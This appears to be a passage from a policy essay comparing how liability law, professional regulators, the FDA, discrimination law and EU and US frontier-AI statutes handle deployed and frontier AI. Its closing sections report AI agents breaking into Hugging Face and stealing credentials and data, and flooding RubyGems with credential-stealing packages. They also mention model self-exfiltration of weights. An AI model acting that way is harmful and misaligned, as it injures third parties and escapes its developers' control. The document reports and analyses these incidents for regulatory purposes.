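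Trout therefore recommends a narrow mandate that covers only a few major developers and only catastrophic risks. Ideally, the developers would jointly own the insurer as a mutual, which would give each of them a reason to watch the others. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in more AI insurance but did not fund the research.

Weil's two measures, punitive damages and compulsory insurance, may also conflict. As Shavell notes, some American law forbids insurance against punitive damages, so a compulsory policy might not cover the awards that matter most. Trout and Koyejo's group reports that other scholars would limit or bar punitive damages to make the liability easier to insure.

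There is a similar disagreement over state support. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which governs American nuclear power, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident's costs, the industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. Trout and Koyejo's group considers this a useful model, partly because the state could demand security measures in return. Weil rejects it for frontier AI because it relieves developers of the largest losses, which they most need to worry about.

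Insurance cannot compensate for extinction, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) observes that liability for the event itself is useless if nobody survives to collect. It proposes that developers post a large sum before deployment and lose it if, for example, they deploy an unsafe AGI without independent safety certification. This penalty is very close to a licensing requirement enforced financially.

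In objecting to the nuclear model, Weil concedes that engineers know how to make reactors safe but no one knows how to do this for arbitrarily capable AI, so no set of rules could ensure safety "short of enforcing a global ban" on models above some level of capability. Weil concludes that developers should bear the risk themselves. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone could accept the same premise and prefer the ban.

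## How existing professional and regulatory channels handle deployed AI

The dispute over bans concerns disasters too large for any company to pay for. The proposal to govern deployed and frontier AI separately includes a more modest claim, that existing channels are enough for the systems people already use. Professional bodies, product regulators and courts have dealt with AI for several years, so the claim can be judged against their record.

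| Channel | Who acts | What triggers action | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' professional duty | Judges and state bar authorities | A false or careless filing | Fines, costs, removal from the case, discipline |
| Doctors' professional duty | Injured patients and state medical boards | Care below the accepted standard | Damages, limits on a licence or loss of it |
| Product approval | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | A company's plan to sell software for a medical purpose | Refusal of clearance, recall |
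| Discrimination law | Rejected applicants and civil rights agencies | Unequal treatment, or unequal results without good reason | Damages, an order to change the practice |
| Product liability and consumer law | Injured users, their families and state attorneys general | A defective product or a misleading claim of safety | Damages, penalties, changes to the product |

### Lawyers who file invented cases

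In July 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA), a national lawyers' organisation, explained in Formal Opinion 512 how lawyers' existing duties apply to generative AI. Lawyers must reasonably understand what a tool can and cannot do, though they need not become experts in the technology. How much of its output they must check depends on the tool and the task. They need a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from its users. Lawyers who bill by the hour cannot charge for time the tool saved them. The opinion is not binding by itself, because state authorities license and discipline lawyers, but most states' rules follow the ABA's model.

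Judges are usually the first to act when a lawyer cites a case that an AI model made up. In federal court, lawyers who sign a brief certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it. If the other side or a judge's clerk looks up a cited case and can't find it, the judge orders the lawyer to explain and then decides on a penalty. Because the lawyer who signed the brief is responsible for it, nobody has to prove how the model produced the citation or whether its developer was careless.

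The penalty in *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made false AI citations a famous problem in 2023, was $5,000. Penalties in 2026 vary widely. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports $3,000 sanctions against two lawyers in Delaware. The judge did not fine a third, who had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from a case and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York case in which the judge first imposed sanctions that ended the case, then added nearly $39,000 for the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations.

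Some cases go on to professional regulators. A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings. Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that the court fined the lawyer and referred the matter to the state bar, which can suspend a licence. In Canada, Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports that the lawyer must pay $31,150 to the Law Society of Ontario, which an expert called the highest such figure from any Canadian court or tribunal.

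Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions worldwide in which a court found that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It had passed 500 entries by November 2025. That is a small number compared with the millions of documents courts receive, but the database includes only cases where somebody noticed the invented material and a judge wrote about it. The growth in entries does not prove that penalties fail to deter, because far more lawyers use AI now than in 2023.

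This channel works as well as it does because false citations are easy to check and the opposing side has every reason to check them. But the opposing side can't always be relied on. Amir (2026), in *'This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario'*, reports that a judge removed lawyers from a case after finding that both sides had used AI. Subtler mistakes are also harder to catch than false citations. If a model overlooks a precedent that would have won the case, nothing in the brief looks wrong, and the client may never find out.

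### Doctors who follow an AI's advice

A doctor who follows bad advice from software generally remains responsible for the patient. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, said that doctors who choose to use AI accept responsibility for how they respond to its recommendations. A patient who sues must show that the doctor's care fell below the standard expected of a competent professional and that this caused the injury.

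In 2019, the law professors Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen examined how malpractice law affects a doctor deciding whether to follow an AI recommendation. Suppose the standard dose of a drug is 10 milligrams and the software recommends 30. If the doctor gives 30 and the patient is harmed, the doctor could be sued for departing from the standard. If the doctor gives 10, a court is unlikely to find negligence, even if 30 would have cured the patient. The safest course for the doctor is therefore to use AI to confirm standard practice. This protects patients from bad recommendations, but they also miss out on better treatments the software recommends, at least until the profession's standard changes.

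Malpractice law assumes that a doctor can tell a correct AI recommendation from a wrong one. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced readers gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%. Because the researchers planted the errors deliberately, the experiment doesn't show how often patients are harmed. It does show that a doctor's sign-off is weaker protection than a lawyer's search for a cited case, because the doctor can't look up the right answer in an index.

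Michelle Mello and Neel Guha reviewed about 800 American tort cases involving AI or ordinary software for a 2024 article and found few court decisions about injuries from AI in medicine. This may be because the tools are safe, because patients don't learn that software influenced their treatment, or because hospitals settle. A patient can sue the hospital or the software's maker, but some hospitals sign contracts in which they take on the maker's share of the risk.

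### What the FDA clears and what it leaves alone

A company usually has to submit software for diagnosing or treating disease to the FDA for review before selling it in the United States. The review starts from the intended use, which is what the company claims the product is for. Most AI devices go through the 510(k) process, in which the company identifies a similar device already on the market, submits tests comparing the two, and asks the FDA to find them "substantially equivalent". A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through a separate classification process, and the riskiest devices need full approval, normally with clinical trials.

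By July 2025 the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries, about three quarters of them for radiology. The great majority had gone through the 510(k) process, which usually requires no clinical trial. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a study in JAMA Health Forum, followed 950 of the devices and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them, or about 6%. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The recalls show that the agency and manufacturers do correct faults, but the early ones suggest that review before sale missed problems that appeared soon after hospitals began using the devices.

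American courts generally let patients sue the maker of a device cleared through 510(k), while full approval blocks many such claims. Courts can therefore supplement the FDA's check before sale by dealing with injuries that occur afterwards.

Much medical software falls outside FDA review. In 2016 Congress exempted software that supports a professional's decision, if it does not analyse medical images or signals and the professional can independently review the reasons for its recommendation. The FDA relaxed its interpretation of that exemption in January 2026. Wellness apps and hospital scheduling tools are also mostly outside its review. So is a general-purpose chatbot whose maker does not market it for medical use, although millions of people may ask it about their symptoms. The agency regulates products, not the practice of medicine, so it does not check whether a clinic's staff follow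 a tool's instructions or whether a tool tested on one population works on that clinic's patients.

Existing oversight of software that reads medical images is close to what the proposal needs. A relevant expert examines the product before sale, a doctor reads its output, and the patient can sue. A legislator worried about superintelligence would add little to that oversight by placing the software under frontier rules.

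### Mobley v. Workday

Discrimination law has no equivalent of the FDA, so an American employer can start using a hiring filter without anyone's approval. Enforcement begins when an applicant complains. Derek Mobley, who is Black, is over 40 and has a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. Many large employers use Workday's software to handle job applications. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026) reports his allegation that the software blocked his applications for more than 100 jobs before employers considered them. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied.

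Workday's main defence is that it is only a vendor and the employers make the hiring decisions. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday may be the employers' agent, because they had delegated part of the work of choosing applicants to it. The ruling matters well beyond Workday, because an applicant could hardly afford to sue every employer separately.

In June 2026 Workday argued that California's civil rights law did not apply. Judge Lin called this "odd" because it would perversely subject a California company to the laws of every other state and country (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*). Later that month, Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that the judge had refused to dismiss the discrimination claims.

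The parties in the case are now disputing whether applicants can sue together. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people over 40 to join a collective action for age discrimination, and more than 15,000 did. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a summary of the court filings, reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group. Workday also opposed nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability that might include millions of applicants. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) explains that if Workday wins, the 15,000 would have to continue with individual suits. Few people would pay for a lawyer and a statistician to dispute one rejection.

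Nearly four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the software discriminates. The old statutes have proved flexible enough to cover a new kind of defendant, but litigation under them has been slow. Some of the plaintiffs have presumably looked for work throughout that time, and employers have had to decide whether to switch the features off without a finding on discrimination.

### Chatbots as defective products

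The leading chatbot cases began with the deaths of teenagers. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024, after months of conversations with characters on the companion chatbot service Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, Character Technologies, that October. Strict liability for a defective product applies only if a court finds that a product is involved. Character Technologies argued that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to treat the output as protected speech at that stage and allowed product claims about the app's design to proceed.

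*Garcia v. Character Technologies* did not reach trial. In January 2026, the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, along with several other families, on undisclosed terms. The lawsuits had already helped change the product. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting people under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters, though public criticism and the threat of legislation probably also contributed. But because the case settled, there was no verdict on whether the product was defective, and other companies can't learn from the outcome what a safe design would be.

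*Raine v. OpenAI* is still pending. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. They allege that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm. If true, this is strong evidence in a design case because it shows that a safer version was available. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It argues that Raine misused the product and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

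California courts have since combined *Raine* with similar suits. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 cases in the coordination order, and Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13. One judge will handle the evidence and legal questions the cases share, many of which concern whether GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was a defective product. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which quotes the motion for coordination, lists five deaths among eight of the cases. The people who died were aged 16 to 48, and a tighter rule for minors would have covered two of them.

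Causation will be difficult to prove in most of these cases. In a separate suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to warn anyone. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* shows that the First Amendment is in dispute there too. Judge Conway's early ruling does not bind that court or the ones in California.

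State attorneys general can sue without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death. In October 2026 eight of them filed coordinated suits against OpenAI, following one by Florida in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as misleading the public, especially parents, about the products' safety. This is ordinary consumer law, the kind a state might use against a toy company. It can also extend to frontier AI, as in Iowa's separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. But consumer law is poorly suited to that purpose, because the company broken into in July had not relied on any promise about ChatGPT.

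### Utah's AI prescriber

All of these channels depend on identifying a person or company that made a decision. Utah is testing an arrangement in which a licensed professional makes fewer and fewer of those decisions. In October 2026, the state began a pilot that allows an AI system from Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions, with prices starting at $4.99 a month. The platform evaluates a patient's symptoms and recommends a medication without an in-person visit, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

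Utah has approved a pilot in which an AI issues initial prescriptions, but the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. The list excludes isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that physicians' oversight loosens in three stages.

| Patients | What a physician does | Who has decided when the patient gets the prescription |
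|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves each prescription before it takes effect | The physician, on the AI's recommendation |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews the AI's decisions afterwards | The AI |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | The AI, usually with no later review by a physician |

If the physician finds no serious error among the first 100 patients, Utah can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3%, by a common statistical rule (divide three by the number of clean cases). After 500 clean cases, the limit falls to 0.6%. That is reassuring for a skin cream, but if the AI then wrote 50,000 prescriptions, a rate of 0.6% would still mean 300 serious errors. These limits also hold only if later patients resemble those already reviewed and the reviewer catches every mistake, and the mammography experiment gives some reason to doubt that reviewers do.

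The weekly samples are slow to reveal faults. If a software update raises the error rate to 1% and the physician checks 20 prescriptions a week, the chance of finding at least one error is about 18% in the first week and about 87% over ten weeks. A larger sample would find the fault sooner but take more of the physician's time, which the service is meant to save.

Utah could allow this because its legislature created an AI office in 2024 with the power to relax existing rules for a particular product, for a limited time and under supervision. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office has to work with the agency that regulates the industry, here the state's Division of Professional Licensing. The contract, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts for 12 months after the service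 opens. It makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring and operating the system. Nolla's terms of service may not limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs, and the company may not sell patients' data.

While a physician approves each prescription, professional duty applies as usual, and a careless approval could lead to a malpractice suit or a complaint to the medical board. From patient 101 onwards, the physician has the duty of an auditor. After patient 500, no individual doctor decides anything about most patients' treatment, and the company's liability replaces professional duty.

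A company with money may be a better defendant than a doctor with a modest insurance policy, but a medical board can act against careless prescribing before it hurts anyone, which liability does not do. Utah's agreement preserves the legal remedies of patients, third parties and the state if someone suffers physical harm, subject to the rules it relaxes, but it leaves the Division of Professional Licensing out of that guarantee. The body that would normally supervise the prescriber has accepted limits on its own role. Utah has other controls, including a safety protocol, outside auditors and the option of letting the agreement expire. These come from one contract, however, and a state that copied the idea without the contract would not have them.

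Doctors have objected to an earlier Utah pilot with higher medical stakes. In January 2026 the state let an AI from Doctronic renew prescriptions for chronic conditions at $4 each. A physician had to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and reviewers would then sample about 10%, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern, and the Utah Department of Commerce responded the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) argued that a renewal is not a clerical task, since a patient may have developed side effects, started another medicine or missed a laboratory test.

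That criticism applies less strongly to acne creams, where a mistake is usually milder and easier to reverse. But it raises the question of who should decide how far to relax the rules. Most members of the board with the relevant medical knowledge had misgivings, and the AI office signed a second agreement within six months.

### When no licensed person is involved

Nolla needed the state's permission because it wanted its AI to prescribe. A general chatbot that only gives advice does not need permission, even if its advice is more dangerous. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death. They allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). In July a Florida pastor had sued OpenAI, alleging that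 inaccurate advice from ChatGPT delayed treatment until the pastor suffered a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, the law regulated a skin cream more closely than the withdrawal of a drug that was keeping someone alive, because licensing rules apply to formal acts such as signing a prescription, and a patient who already has the pills can change the dose without one. A doctor who carelessly wrote a withdrawal schedule could lose the right to practise, but OpenAI has no medical licence, so the family's only remedy is a product or negligence claim after the death.

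Clients who ask a chatbot for legal help also lose the privilege that normally lets them keep conversations with a lawyer from the other side in a dispute. i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026) reports that a federal court in New York ruled that conversations with chatbots are not privileged, so what a client types about a dispute may become evidence for the opponent.

### When the victim cannot see the harm

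Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar qualifications apply for jobs through the same filter, which passes 500 of the men and 300 of the women. The women's rate is 60% of the men's, well below the 80% that American regulators have long used as a rough warning sign. Anyone with the totals can see the gap, but each rejected woman sees only her own rejection email, which 500 men also received.

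The *Mobley* plaintiffs have run into this problem even with lawyers and a court's power to demand documents. To belong to the age collective, an applicant must have been scored, sorted, ranked or screened by Workday's AI features. Bot Mutiny reports Workday's argument that there is no evidence this happened to most of those who joined. Of the employers covered by the plaintiffs' declarations, 112 had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not. Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over does not include it. These are one party's arguments, but they show how hard it is for applicants to establish basic facts that Workday and its customers could find in their records.

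Families suing over chatbots can face a similar obstacle. Bot Mutiny describes the complaint in *Emma Doe v. Google*, a case about a 13-year-old and Google's Gemini chatbot. The complaint is built from school records of the child's searches, which include Gemini's replies only where the child pasted or repeated them, and it accuses Google of withholding the rest of the conversation.

### When the agency lacks power or staff

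Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day. But the law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, examined 391 employers and found 18 published audits.

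The city department in charge relied mainly on complaints and received two in two years. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the department's work. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17. They also found that the city's information line misdirected most test calls about the law. The problem was weak enforcement more than a lack of legal authority, and a stricter law enforced by the same department might have achieved no more.

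Federal enforcement has weakened for a different reason. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to give low priority to disparate impact cases, in which a neutral-looking rule produces unequal results without proven intent to discriminate. Cases about hiring filters usually rely on this theory because software rarely leaves evidence of a motive. Applicants can still sue privately, but they are less likely to get help from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that can demand an employer's records on their behalf. Existing channels can therefore shrink without any change in the statute, and a proposal to rely on them for deployed AI also depends on whoever controls their priorities and budgets.

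### General AI statutes or narrow repairs

Some critics, including Tokson, Arbel and Lin, conclude that deployed AI needs its own general law. Those three want oversight from design to the changes made after release. The European Union has done this with its high-risk rules, and Colorado passed the best-known American version in 2024. Colorado's law required developers and users of AI in important decisions, such as hiring, lending and health care, to take reasonable care against discrimination. The main advantage of such a law is that it makes the company look for the harm. A rejected applicant no longer needs to suspect bias, find a lawyer and win access to the data before anyone calculates the pass rates.

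Colorado's experience also shows the difficulty of this approach. The legislature postponed the law's start date, and by April 2026, almost two years after the governor signed it, the law had not protected any applicants. That month, Elon Musk's xAI was challenging it in court as vague, as an attempt to regulate development in other states, and as a violation of free speech. Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation and Other AI Developments* reports that the Justice Department then moved to join the case against Colorado, and that a judge barred the state from enforcing the law pending a further ruling.

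Opponents of general statutes reply that legislators can fix each gap as they find it. Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 2026, stops employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, which Mills calls the strictest employer-liability provision in any state. In 2025, Illinois barred companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional. California prohibits AI products from implying that their health advice comes from someone with a licence. Legislatures can write laws like these without defining everything that counts as AI, and employers and app makers can tell fairly well from reading them what to change.

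The companion chatbot laws are the clearest examples. New York's, in effect since November 2025, requires operators of AI companions to have a procedure for responding when a user expresses thoughts of suicide, including a referral to crisis services, and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, imposes similar duties and adds protections for users the operator knows to be minors, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break and measures against sexually explicit content. An injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

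These laws help with problems that the *Garcia* and *Raine* families faced. The legislature has decided that good design includes a suicide protocol, so a plaintiff no longer has to persuade a court that it does. The attorney general can act on a missing protocol before anybody dies. It is too early to know whether the required steps save lives, and a reminder every three hours that the companion is a machine may do little for a lonely teenager who already knows that.

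General-purpose models also easily fall outside narrow laws. California's statute excludes several kinds of software, including bots used only for customer service and some voice assistants. According to Bot Mutiny, the claim against Google under that law may depend on one of these exclusions. People use the same chatbot for homework and for comfort, so its maker can argue that it is not a companion. Laws can also come late. California's governor signed SB 243 about 20 months after Sewell Setzer's death, and no comparable statute yet covers every chatbot that advises patients on changing their medication.

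The case for narrow statutes is strongest where a harm is easy to recognise and the legislature can name the missing precaution. It is weaker for hidden discrimination, which applicants often can't prove. Connecticut's rule removes an excuse for employers whose discrimination has already been discovered, but it does not help anyone detect it. Requiring employers to record pass rates by sex, race and age, and to report them to a regulator with enough staff to review them, would help more with detection than another prohibition. This would still be an ordinary rule on use, and nobody would have to judge how close the software is to the frontier.

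## Laws that place separate duties on frontier developers

The European Union and several American states already regulate the developers of the most capable models separately from the hospitals, employers and app makers that use AI. Their laws require developers to assess dangers, write down how they will manage them and report serious incidents to a public authority, but none forbids anyone to build a model. These duties are new. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that as of July 2025 only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI. The break-in at Hugging Face a year later showed that such laws would miss a great deal.

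### The European Union's two sets of duties

The European Commission originally designed the AI Act for systems with a particular purpose, such as ranking job applicants. Legislators added a section on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, the Act treats a model as a component of a system, which is the finished product that someone puts to use.

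The Act classifies a hiring filter by its intended purpose, and hiring is on its list of high-risk uses, along with credit scoring, school admissions and some police work. A company that wants to sell the filter must identify and reduce the risks, check its training data, keep technical records and design the filter so that a person can supervise it. Before selling the filter, the company must assess whether it meets these requirements and register it in an EU database. AI in a product that already needs outside inspection, such as many medical devices, goes through that inspection instead. An employer that buys the filter also has duties, including following the instructions and assigning someone competent to oversee it.

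If the filter later causes a serious incident, its maker must report it to the authority in the country where it happened. *EU AI Act serious incident reporting*, a practical guide, lists deadlines of 15 days in ordinary cases, 10 days after a death and two days for the most severe or widespread cases.

The Act's duties for frontier models apply regardless of the model's purpose. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that level. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the systemic risks, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. It must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI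 has signed, sets out how a developer can meet these duties.

One company can have both sets of duties. If OpenAI sold a hiring filter built on Astra, it would answer to the AI Office for the model and to national authorities for the filter. If another company built the filter, that company would have the duties for the filter. The Act bans a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, but does not ban any level of capability.

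In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems through a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, but it did not change the main dates for models.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models newly placed on the market |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, including with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models that were on the market before August 2025 |
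| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, originally due in August 2027 |

The Commission can therefore already fine the developer of a frontier model, while the maker of a hiring filter has another year before its main duties begin. The official reason for delaying those duties was that technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready. Companies had also lobbied for more time. Critics who think concern about advanced AI displaces work on present harms could nevertheless cite this timetable. Europe's older laws on discrimination and data protection still apply to hiring filters.

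### Three state laws

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first American law on frontier AI safety. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, notes that the law applies to model developers and not to "deployers", the businesses that use AI tools to deal with customers. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take the same approach.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
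|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers, with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a transparency report for each new frontier model | A safety framework; they must also register with the state | A safety framework |
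| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Required |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year, from 2028 |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | Civil penalties |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists further differences between the California and New York laws. California protects employees who report dangers. New York lets a regulator write detailed rules, whereas California's definitions change only if the legislature acts on official recommendations. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

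SB 53 also covers models that have no customers. According to the law firm O'Melveny, large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This partly covers internal use, which rules on products miss. But as the Institute for Law & AI points out, the developer decides which assessments to conduct, so a company that conducts fewer will have less to report.

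Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the California law sets no minimum for what a company must promise in its safety framework. A developer could publish a framework admitting that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk, or drop an inconvenient promise by publishing a new version. California can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, so promising more exposes it to more penalties. Customers and journalists can compare the frameworks, which encourages developers to promise more, but this has less effect on security measures that outsiders can't observe.

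The penalties are small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* puts the EU's maximum fine for failing to report at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. California's maximum for one missed report is $1 million, about half an hour of turnover for the same company.

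Stricter versions came close to becoming law. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in the RAISE Act, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) listed as a main difference from California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act closer to SB 53. The final laws in both states require developers to explain how they handle a dangerous model, but don't give the government a specific power to stop its release.

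### The White House accord

The federal government has no comparable statute. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, is more critical and summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the accord has four layers of oversight, with both internal and external audits, and that Washington was considering whether to give it legal force.

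The accord now has deadlines. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for deciding what they should check.

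Because the accord is voluntary, missing a deadline breaks no law. But a state could sue a company for deception if the company told customers that outside auditors had approved its controls when they had not, as it could sue any business that advertised a false safety certificate. The state would have a much weaker case against a company that publicly left the accord.

### Whether Europe required a report of the July break-in

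OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the EU's AI Office, but the Institute for Law & AI doubts that the Act clearly required it to. Legislators wrote the definition of a "serious incident" for AI systems and never adapted it to models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights protected by EU law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits the break-in, but "property" appears to mean physical objects in this part of the Act. The agents stole credentials and accessed data, including five customer datasets according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), but damaged nothing physical.

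The Commission's guidelines fill the gap by including serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. One of their examples is "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. The Institute reasons that if the guidelines cover a breach caused by the model itself, they can also cover a model that attacks someone else. The Code of Practice supports this reading because it asks developers to report breaches to which their models contributed, within five days of learning of them. OpenAI knew of the break-in by 21 July, when it publicly accepted responsibility, so a report would have been due by 26 July.

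Neither document binds a court, so a developer willing to litigate could still rely on the narrower text. But a signatory such as OpenAI has good reason to follow both, since only the Commission enforces the Act's rules on models.

The Act is also difficult to apply to this attack because it generally covers models on the EU market, and OpenAI did not intend to release the prototype that led the attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale on 9 July, also took part. The duty to report arises even if a model contributed only indirectly to a serious incident, so the Institute thinks Sol's involvement is the more natural trigger, and that a report would then have to cover the prototype as well. Sol played such a small part that if OpenAI had postponed its release until August, the attack on Hugging Face would have been almost the same, but the case for a duty to report it would have been much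 weaker.

A purely internal experiment could fall outside the duty to report if the model has not reached the market. It mattered less that the models were under test. The Act requires adversarial testing, and the Code expects developers to measure a model's full abilities, which often means lowering its safeguards. It would be odd if testing that the law requires also excused a developer from reporting a disaster during a test.

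Two other incidents suggest that reporting still depends heavily on the developer. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The Institute suggests clearer definitions and a "safe harbor" like aviation's, which gives people who report incidents some protection from sanctions. That would probably produce more reports, though the AI Office would have to make sure that companies couldn't escape the consequences of reckless testing by promptly reporting an incident.

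### Whether the American laws required one

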